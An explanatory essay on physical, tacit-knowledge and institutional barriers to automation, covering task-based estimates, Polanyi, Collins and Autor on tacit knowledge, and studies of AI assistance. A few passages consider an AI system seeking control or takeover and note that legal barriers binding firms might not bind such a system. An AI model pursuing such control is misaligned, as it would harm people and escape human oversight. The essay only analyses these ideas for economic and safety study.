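# Physical, tacit-knowledge and institutional barriers to automation, and how far they slow AI-driven change

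## What has to be automated, and what counts as a barrier

Barriers to automation are features of work and its surroundings that stop machines from doing what people do, or slow the change. Some are physical, such as the difficulty of gripping a wet pipe. Others include know-how that nobody has written down (tacit knowledge), experiments that can't be sped up, and laws, contracts and habits. These barriers became more important once AI systems could do much of the work that people do on computers, because every economy also depends on building, carrying, nursing, cooking and repair. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this other work will limit economic growth. Some expect it to restrain growth for decades, while others think that even an economy with few robots could grow several times over. The barriers also matter for AI safety, because an AI system that gained power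 over people would still depend on power stations, which people or machines would have to maintain.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work, such as loading a part or reading a scan, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person did. Replacing a household boiler, for example, involves four tasks: diagnosis (working out what is wrong with the old boiler and choosing a new one), access (getting to the house and clearing a way to the cupboard where the boiler hangs), fitting (taking down the old boiler and connecting the new one to gas, water and flue) and certification (testing the new boiler and signing for its safety). One heating engineer may do all four in a day, but a machine that can do the diagnosis is no nearer to doing the fitting.

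Most research starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes some 900 occupations as lists of tasks. Its entries often combine several activities. For example, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, split the entry "Diagnose and repair heating systems" in two. The diagnosis takes judgement but can be done entirely on a computer, while the repair takes little reasoning but requires physical work in a place not designed for robots. Anyone who rates the entry as a whole will mark it as out of AI's reach, so the diagnosis, which software can already do, is not counted.

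A machine can also take over part of a task. Researchers at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describe a spectrum from no automation to partial to full automation, and advise firms to choose how much to automate based on how many subtasks the work contains.

Losing a task does not necessarily leave a worker worse off, either. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes work by the economists Freund and Mann, who sorted about 20,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 clusters and estimated how wages would change if language models took over record processing completely. In their estimates, occupations that involve a lot of record processing gained on average. Radiologists' employment grew by about 3 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI got much better at reading scans, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us*. I would not use either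 result to predict what happens when most of a job's tasks are automated at once, since both concern jobs that kept plenty of other work.

### Cognitive and physical work

Cognitive labour here means work that a person can do entirely through a computer, and physical labour means all other work. *Working with AI* (2025) counts a task as physical if it requires touching or moving objects or people, excluding typing and using a mouse. A language model sorted all 18,796 O\*NET tasks by that rule. Two people checked a random 200 and agreed with the model on 183 and 184 of them, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so the distinction is reasonably sharp for single tasks. It also fits older economic measures. *GDPval* (2025), the paper behind an OpenAI test of AI systems on professional work, finds that occupations' shares of digital tasks closely match established scores for cognitive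 and manual content. One odd result of the definition is that a surgeon's judgement while operating counts as physical labour.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The definition doesn't include physical work, so AGI could arrive while people still fit every boiler. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of economic, political or physical systems, and people cannot take that control back. Whether AGI would make a takeover easy depends partly on how much of the physical world an AI system can control while working only through a computer.

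### How much work a computer can reach

The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home predates the current AI systems. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, wanted to know how much of the US economy could continue during the COVID-19 lockdowns. They used O\*NET's survey answers to exclude every occupation with a feature that clearly rules out home working, such as daily work outdoors or heavy use of vehicles and equipment. That left 37 per cent of jobs, which paid 46 per cent of wages. They called the figure an upper bound because they ignored features that merely make home working difficult. For example, it counts 98 per cent of teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable to would lower the total by about six percentage points.

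The average hides an enormous spread between sectors:

| US industry | Share of jobs that people could do at home |
|---|---|
| Education | 83% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 80% |
| Finance and insurance | 76% |
| Construction | 19% |
| Transport and warehousing | 19% |
| Retail | 14% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 8% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 4% |

Even the low sector figures overstate how much hands-on work can be done from home, since construction firms also employ estimators and accountants. Looking at occupations instead, Dingel and Neiman found that practically nobody who builds, cooks or cleans could work from home, and only 1 per cent of those in installation, maintenance and repair, the group that includes the heating engineer. Fewer jobs can be done from home in poorer countries, with under a quarter in Mexico and Turkey compared with more than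 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Whether a job can be done from home under lockdown is a rough proxy for whether software could take it over. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to label individual O\*NET tasks instead of whole jobs, and classed 34 per cent of tasks as remote. Only about 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote. Much remote work is therefore part of jobs that also require someone to be physically present, such as the heating engineer's.

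The newest estimate comes from a March 2026 working paper by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, which weights each task by the working time Americans spend on it. Purely digital tasks take 48.9 per cent of that time. Another 14.8 per cent goes on tasks that require sensing a place or moving through it without handling objects, such as an inspection. The remaining 36.3 per cent requires manipulation, and more than half of this takes place in settings that vary unpredictably, such as a boiler cupboard. The ratings came from three language models, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. O\*NET is also out of date, and still has photographers developing film in darkrooms. But a separate estimate by McKinsey Global Institute puts physical work at about 35 per cent of US hours, which suggests that the physical share is near a third. The estimates differ more on how much of the remaining work can be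 done entirely on a screen.

AI systems had become very capable at that digital work by late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, matched or beat professionals on 83 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's own test, which covers 44 occupations, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI system completes on half its attempts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 38 per cent in March 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Tests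 of this kind have clear instructions and checkable answers, and the tasks AI systems complete reliably are much shorter than the longest they can sometimes complete. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but only tasks of about 70 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. AI systems are much less capable at physical tasks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give a completion rate of 38 per cent on BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of 1,000 household tasks.

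### Capability gap, diffusion lag and weak link

The claim that AI "can't replace" heating engineers can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

People may use "barrier" to mean a capability gap, where no machine can do the task. Fitting a boiler in an ordinary house is a fair example in 2026. If such a gap can be closed, research will close it, and the right way to check whether the gap exists is to test the machine.

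A diffusion lag is the time between a technology working and its being widely used. Software may diagnose boiler faults well while most engineers have never opened it, because their firm has not bought it, does not trust it, or has not worked out who pays when it is wrong. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that technology already demonstrated, sometimes only in a laboratory, could in theory automate activities that fill 57 per cent of US working hours, 44 points through software and 13 through robots. It also warns that adoption may take decades. The 57 per cent is an estimate of capability, so it does not indicate when anyone's work will change. Similarly, a survey that finds few firms using AI for a task does not show that AI is bad at it.

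A weak link is an essential task whose output limits the whole, however productive the other tasks become. In a made-up example, an engineer takes ten hours to replace a boiler: two for diagnosis, one for access, six for fitting and one for certification. If software takes over the diagnosis, the engineer can replace a quarter more boilers in the same time. If robots also take over access and fitting, the engineer only has to certify the work and can cover ten times as many boilers as at the start. Faster robots would not raise that number, because each boiler would still need an hour of the engineer's time for certification.

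This is why the last few per cent of a job matter so much. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, of September 2025, estimates that AI could perform only about 1 per cent of US jobs entirely without significant oversight. For more than a quarter of employment, though, it could do between 90 and 99 per cent of the work. By the same arithmetic as in the boiler example, automating 90 per cent of a job lets a worker produce at most ten times as much, and automating 99 per cent at most a hundred times as much. The worker stops being the limit only at 100 per cent. The estimates rest on ratings that researchers first made for early, text-only language models, so the shares have probably changed, but the work AI cannot do still limits output. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a hopeful view of this in May 2026, saying that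 if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* illustrates his remark with a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the day on strategy and clients, at a lower price and perhaps for more clients.

Analysts disagree about whether physical tasks as a group are a weak link for the whole economy. One at Epoch AI doubts that they are, mainly because the US economy shrank less than many economists had predicted when offices emptied in 2020.

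### Stop, limit or delay

A barrier stops automation if people keep doing the task no matter how much time passes or how good machines get. It limits automation if machines continue to spread but automation levels off below the level it would have reached without the barrier. It delays automation if automation eventually reaches that same level, but later.

Certification could be any of these. If the law lets only a licensed person sign, and that law never changes, it stops the automation of that task and, through the weak link, limits the number of boilers each engineer can handle. If legislators change the law after ten years, it only delayed automation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga guess that such laws take 5 to 15 years to change. They put acts that need a person by definition, such as sworn testimony or a patient's consent, in a separate class, which takes up 0.1 per cent of US working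 time. Even there, they point out, the obstacle is a social decision about who counts as a person. Outright stops therefore seem to be rare, and much of the argument about barriers is about whether a given barrier limits automation or delays it.

Whether a delay counts as a barrier also depends on the time horizon. A firm planning five years ahead can treat a fifteen-year delay as permanent, but the same delay matters little to someone asking what the economy will look like in 2060.

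Three questions follow for any barrier. The first is whether it stops, limits or delays, and over what period.

Barriers also differ in whether more intelligence weakens them. Better software can weaken even a physical barrier. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* reports that one of its two authors diagnosed and repaired household plumbing by showing photographs to Claude. A person still turned the wrench, but plumbers had largely been selling the knowledge of which wrench to turn, and the software supplied that without a robot. More intelligence doesn't weaken a licence requirement in this way, because a better diagnosis doesn't change who may sign off on the work.

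Finally, a barrier that binds a firm seeking profit may not bind an AI system seeking control. A heating company follows the certification rule because it wants to be paid, stay insured and avoid lawsuits. A system trying to take control has no such reason, so a barrier that would hold back the industry for a decade might not hold back the system at all. But both would need people or robots to install the new boiler.

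## Tacit knowledge and its kinds

A machine that replaced the heating engineer would need the engineer's knowledge, including the parts nobody has written down. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Codified knowledge is written down in a form others can learn from, such as a boiler's installation manual. The difference matters for automation because, for most of the history of computing, a programmer had to spell out every step of a task before a machine could do it.

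### Polanyi's account

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but we usually can't say how.

Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, from the same year, explains how this can happen. Polanyi distinguishes focal awareness of the thing we are attending to from subsidiary awareness of the clues we rely on while attending to it. Someone who feels their way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they feel the tip touching a wall instead, though the jerks still guide them. Switching attention back to the clues can ruin the performance, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and freezes. This is one reason interviewing a skilled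 worker may not produce a usable list of instructions.

Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify those syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

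Polanyi's best-known example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. To correct a lean, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean (r ∝ v²/α). At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and learning the formula doesn't help anyone stay upright. So knowledge can be tacit for the person who uses it even when a physicist can describe the same act with a formula.

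Polanyi went further and argued that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to match its words to real pedals and turn its instructions into a skill. Polanyi's claim is plausible about people, but it can't explain why some tasks are hard to automate. It applies to arithmetic as much as to cycling, and computers have done arithmetic better than people for decades. An argument about automation needs the narrower claim that, for some tasks, nobody can give a machine detailed enough instructions.

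### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) gives three reasons why people leave knowledge unstated. These reasons lead to different expectations about machines.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't. In a later reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". The person who knows may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a learner needs to hear. An engineer might never mention that one model of boiler leaks at a particular seal, because every colleague already knows, but anyone who asked the right question could write the answer down.

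Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. It includes balancing on a bicycle and, in the heating trade, feeling when a joint is tight enough. Collins thinks science can in principle explain such skills, even if the explanation doesn't help the person performing them. He suggests that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals acquire it by taking part in the group's life. The rules of a language are the standard example. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how imperfect a finished product may be before it stops being acceptable, because that depends on the particular society. The heating engineer makes a similar judgement in deciding whether visible pipework will pass as a neat job. Collins says that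 nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that a genius might explain it tomorrow.

Most skilled work mixes all three. Riding a bicycle takes balance, which is somatic, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect, which is collective. Collins points out that all three feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. Apprenticeship is therefore poor evidence that a skill can't be written down. An apprentice may be picking up rules the master follows without knowing them, as Polanyi believed, or may just be hearing things nobody bothered to put in the manual.

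In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry contrasts Polanyi's interest in the process of knowing with Collins's interest in which knowledge people can make explicit. Collins's question is more useful for automation.

### Trade secrets and local knowledge

Collins counts secrets as relational knowledge, because an outsider can only get them from someone who knows. When studying automation, though, it helps to treat trade secrets separately. A formula in a company safe is codified knowledge that its owner withholds from rivals but can already program into a machine. When knowledge is tacit in the ordinary sense, even the firm that employs the skilled worker has no codified version to program.

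Local knowledge is a different kind. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that central planners could never gather all the "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that an economy uses. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could tell anyone which ships those are, but planners have difficulty collecting such facts because they are spread across very many people and soon go out of date. A heating firm's knowledge that a supplier has one boiler left this afternoon is also local. A shared stock database would provide that information, but it could not convey the feel of a tight joint.

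### Copying a laser and a bomb

Collins first studied the problem in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. It already worked in North American laboratories, and published descriptions were available. Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build one. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes his main finding that no scientist succeeded using only published or other written sources. Everyone who copied the laser had got a crucial part of the know-how through personal contact and discussion. Even a scientist who already had a working laser had difficulty building a second one like it.

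Collins later gave an example of what the documents left out. One electrical connection, the top lead, had to be short because its inductance mattered. Some early builders, not knowing this, made it short only because they were copying a design that worked. Thornton objects that this is a strange example of tacit knowledge, since apparently nobody knew anything about the lead. The objection seems right, but the example still matters for automation because copying a working machine can pass on features that nobody understands and that a written account would probably omit.

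In his 1971 dissertation, Collins compared learning to build the laser to learning a language. He had not heard of Polanyi until a referee pointed out the connection. His 1974 paper made the laser a standard case of tacit knowledge, but he has since concluded that much of the knowledge the builders lacked was relational. If so, the laser is good evidence that scientific papers leave out things a builder needs, but weak evidence that nobody could have written them down.

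Nuclear weapons are the best-known case on a larger scale. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that drawings and physics are not enough to make a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, but did not test its own until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took from January 1947, when the government decided to build a bomb, until October 1952 to test one. Each country's teams had to develop much of the practical skill of shaping plutonium and casting explosives precisely through their own work, because written descriptions did not supply it.

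Both countries also had to build reactors and chemical plants to produce the plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions, so those delays of four to six years are not a measure of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers are more direct evidence. The designers relied on judgement about how far they could trust a calculation or depart from a tested design, and newcomers developed that judgement over years of working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, the skill could be lost with the people who had it. Their successors would then have to reinvent some of it, even if they had the documents.

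### Autor's argument

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, turned Polanyi's remark into an argument about computers. Autor is a labour economist at MIT, and he wanted to explain why computers had replaced some kinds of work and not others. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To program a computer to do a task in the conventional way, someone has to understand the full sequence of steps and write it down.
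2. People do many tasks without knowing the rules they follow.
3. So programmers can't, in that way, make a computer do those tasks.

The first premise describes ordinary software. A payroll program reproduces the steps a clerk once followed, and it has no steps for cases the programmer forgot. Autor's examples of the second premise include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognising a species of bird from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph.

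He illustrates the difficulty with chairs. If a programmer defines a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss chairs that have no arms or no back. If the programmer loosens the definition to include them, the program will also count tables as chairs. A child gets nearly all of these cases right but can't give a definition that works.

Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox. Computer scientists had already noticed something similar, known as Moravec's paradox, that skills easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa. Autor preferred Polanyi's version because it explains why. People invented arithmetic and formal logic as explicit systems of rules that programmers could copy into software, but balance, vision and common sense evolved, and nobody had a set of rules for them.

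### Growth at the top and bottom of the wage scale

The economic part of the argument starts with the falling price of computing. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. This gave firms a strong reason to replace workers with computers in tasks that followed explicit rules, which economists call routine tasks. Many of these were in mid-paid jobs such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory production.

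The tasks that computers could not take over fell into two groups. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition or persuasion, and are concentrated in well-paid professional and managerial jobs. Manual tasks, in Autor's sense, require people to adapt to a situation, recognise what they see and hear, or deal with others in person. They are concentrated in low-paid jobs such as cleaning, food preparation and home care. If computers replace routine work, employment should shift towards both ends of the wage scale, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

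The employment data fit this fairly well. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of employment in 1979 to 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage jobs also lost share in all 16 European Union countries that Autor examined.

Growth in low-paid jobs did not necessarily raise their pay. Autor argues that automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, as when an excavator lets a construction worker move far more earth than a shovel would. But many people can do cleaning or kitchen work without long training, and workers who lose routine jobs add to their number, which holds wages down. Tacit knowledge that almost everyone has can therefore protect a job from computers without making it well paid.

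The pattern also weakened after 2000, when growth in high-skill jobs slowed sharply even though Polanyi's paradox should have continued to protect them. Autor doubts that computers had begun to replace professionals, because investment in computers and software fell as a share of the economy at about the same time. He puts more weight on the end of the dot-com boom, the later financial crisis and competition from China. He also acknowledges that trade, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage affected jobs and pay throughout the period. Job polarisation is reasonable evidence that computers replaced routine work, but it can't show how much of the remaining work was safe because it relied on tacit knowledge.

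### Uncodified or uncodifiable

Autor's second premise covers both tasks whose rules nobody has worked out yet and tasks whose rules nobody could ever work out. The MIT economist Michael Piore writes in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* that tacit knowledge is uncodified, but that it is a puzzle whether someone could codify it.

Piore came to the question by watching factories install new equipment. The engineers who designed a machine, or the people who sold it, got it running alongside the plant's maintenance staff and gradually handed it over to workers with less formal training. Piore had expected the plant to follow a blueprint that came with the machine. The workers understood the machine differently from its designers and had great trouble explaining what they did. They often altered the equipment too. Piore thinks some of what they knew may have been new to the world.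 If he is right, nobody could have written it down in advance, because it did not exist until people had used the machine.

This kind of learning can raise productivity substantially. Piore mentions a Swedish ironworks at Horndal where productivity rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years, or roughly a third in total, with no additional capital investment. Workers may also have made improvements they could easily describe, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gain came from know-how they couldn't express.

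Piore also objects to studying work one task at a time. Some of the knowledge that keeps production running is about how tasks fit together, and a list of separate tasks leaves it out. In the boiler example, an engineer who notices a damp cupboard while gaining access to the boiler may change both the diagnosis and the fitting. Software that handled only the diagnosis would get that information only if someone thought to pass it on.

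Collins's categories partly answer Piore. Relational knowledge could be codified but hasn't been, and a firm that needs it can pay someone to ask questions and take notes. Somatic knowledge is harder to capture, but researchers can measure what a person's body does even when the person can't describe it. Collective knowledge is the most likely to be uncodifiable, partly because the practices it belongs to keep changing. Piore makes a similar point about language, which soon develops beyond what any grammar book describes.

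Thornton objects to how Collins draws these lines. Collins treats knowledge as less tacit once a machine can do the same thing, but a skilled typist's knowledge of the keyboard doesn't change when someone builds a typing robot. Thornton argues that Collins has confused a person's knowledge with the process the person carries out. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it matters much less for predicting automation, because an employer who wants a letter typed needs a machine that can carry out the process, whether or not it knows what the typist knows.

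### What the argument rules out

Piore reads Autor as claiming that tacit knowledge is uniquely human and that machines could never completely replace it. Autor is more cautious in his paper. He describes the obstacles as very large in 2014 and reports that computer scientists disagreed about how far new methods would overcome them.

The logic supports the cautious version. If nobody knows the rules for a task, nobody can program a machine by writing them down. To conclude that no machine can do the task, Autor would also have had to assume that writing down the rules is the only way to get a machine to do it. He did not assume this, and his paper describes two ways around the problem.

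One way to automate work that depends on tacit skill is to change the task so that it no longer needs the skill, which David Autor calls environmental control. Car factories use robots to install windscreens because every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. Repair firms still sent technicians to replace broken windscreens, since each job meant removing the damaged glass and preparing a frame in unpredictable condition. In warehouses using robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, the robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to people, who picked out the goods by hand. Nobody had codified the skill of picking, but the warehouse needed much less human dexterity because workers no longer had to walk, climb and search. Boiler makers could do something similar by agreeing on a standard wall plate and connections, although the millions of boilers already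 in homes would still need someone who could deal with old pipes.

The other way is machine learning, in which a system infers how to do a task from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

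## How far machines can learn tacit knowledge

Engineers first tried to get around the problem by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into hundreds or thousands of "if... then" rules. The resulting expert systems of the 1980s diagnosed diseases or recommended loans. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes their commercial success as limited, which we would expect from Polanyi's account of skill. A learning system can instead acquire a skill from examples, from trial and error with rewards, or from records of experts at work.

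### Learning from examples

Suppose a firm wants software that can identify a boiler fault from a photograph. It collects thousands of photographs, and its engineers label each one with the fault they found. The software is a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first its guesses are random. A training program measures how wrong each guess is, works out how to change every weight so that the error shrinks slightly, and repeats this many times over all the examples. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimise the average error

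(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of photographs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is the engineer's label, f_w(xᵢ) is the network's guess, and ℓ measures how far the guess is from the label. The firm then tests the network on photographs that were not used in training.

The engineers only have to recognise faults, as the child in Autor's example recognises chairs. The rule the network learns is spread across its weights, and its makers usually can't extract it. The firm has therefore automated the diagnosis without codifying it.

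Large language models learn in much the same way, but the label is the next word of a text, so nobody has to add it by hand and the supply of examples is enormous. A model can learn how a tactful refusal sounds from the many refusals people have written, even though nobody has defined tact for it. But it can't learn from examples that nobody recorded, or that their owners keep private. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes an argument about this limit by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point to trade secrets and to each organisation's unwritten habits, which a new employee picks up but which are missing from the public text used to train models.

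The examples also have to resemble the cases the system will handle later. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it.

### Trial with a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. It doesn't need examples of good work. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. According to Second Thoughts, it took three hours to become better than any human player in history. Because it wasn't copying people, what it could learn wasn't limited by their skill.

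Chess suits this method because every game has a clear result and games are easy to repeat. Some programming is similar, since a computer can test new code in seconds. Much office work has no such test. A business strategy, for example, may take years to show results, and by then too much else has changed to tell what the strategy contributed. Developers can use people's ratings as the reward instead, but then the system learns what raters approve of, which may differ from what works.

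In laboratories and factories the result is often easy to measure, but each attempt uses up materials and machine time. Simulation reduces both, but a simulator leaves out whatever its builders didn't know, which may be the tacit part. Other trials can harm the people they affect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies probably won't allow developers to scale these up quickly. A more intelligent system may need fewer attempts, but each one would still take as many resources and be no more acceptable.

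### Records of experts at work

A system can also learn by predicting what an expert did next in each recorded situation. It then reproduces habits that the expert never mentions and may not be aware of. Some of Collins's laser builders copied the short top lead in the same way. If the records include outcomes, developers can give more weight to the experts whose work turned out best.

Imitating experts only works if the record captures what the expert noticed as well as what the expert did. A typed conversation comes close to capturing both. A heating engineer's invoice may show that the engineer replaced a valve, but it won't include the noise that made the engineer suspect it. Rare problems leave few records of any kind. Pure imitation also gives a system no way to become much better than the best people it copies, so developers who want better performance have to add learning by trial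 and reward.

### Passing on the habits of good support agents

Customer support by typed chat suits this approach unusually well, because the chats are already recorded and each one has an outcome. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The agents' firm introduced an assistant, built on the early OpenAI language model GPT-3, that suggested replies the agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

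The firm gave agents the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare each agent's change in output with that of agents who didn't have the assistant in the same month. Problems solved per hour rose by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The study's 2023 draft put the gains at 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices. Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a check based on when each agent's team first got access found gains at least as large.

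If the assistant was passing on the habits of top agents, those agents should have gained little from it. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, as long as they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so this estimate is noisy, but it suggests that agents had learned something and weren't just pasting in text.

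This is good evidence that a model can pick up experts' unstated habits and pass them on. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from this, because the assistant also gave agents links to the firm's technical documents, which are codified knowledge. The study also doesn't show that the assistant could have done the job alone. Even when working normally, it made no suggestion in 30 to 40 per cent of chats, and it could fail to make one on topics with too little training data. It saved the largest share of time on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom practised but which still appeared often enough in the records for the model to learn from.

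In the longer term, the assistant may have fewer original solutions to learn from. Top agents accepted more of its suggestions over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work, and later versions of the assistant learn from those same agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during the study.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder case, since written protocols leave out much of the skill and beginners usually learn beside someone experienced. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far language models could replace that person. They were concerned that models might help untrained people do dangerous biology. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language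 models of the time (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks without human guidance.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

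Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models didn't help, though it counts against a very large benefit.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that someone with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help is the most likely reading, but no help remains possible. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually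 passed the earlier ones.

The trial's results are often a poor guide to tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. But growing cells without a mentor was less hard than the researchers had expected, and about 55 per cent of the internet-only group and 69 per cent of the model group managed it. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers to questions about genetic design. That was a failure of explicit knowledge, which a better model could correct without any more knowledge of manual technique.

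Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the same month, novices with models beat those without on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so we can't infer from the laboratory trial how much a current one would help. The trial also tested people learning from a machine, so it is better evidence about AI-directed human labour (people doing physical work on an AI system's instructions) than about machines doing laboratory work themselves.

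### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

If AI learns written knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, it should threaten beginners most, because they have textbook knowledge but little experience. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this pattern in US payroll records covering millions of workers. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people, and there was no sign that they were dismissing more.

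The August 2026 update still offers codified and tacit knowledge as a possible explanation, but calls the evidence "suggestive". It measures reliance on codified knowledge mainly by the formal education an occupation requires, and reliance on tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training required. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

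After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for tacit knowledge holds up, but the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant and could reflect a bad period for graduate jobs. But universities largely teach codified knowledge, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this uncertainty and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

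The explanation also seems to conflict with the customer-support study, where the software helped beginners most, by giving them some of the habits of experienced colleagues. The explanation and that finding could both be true if experience protects workers only where no one has recorded it for a model to learn from, but neither study tests this.

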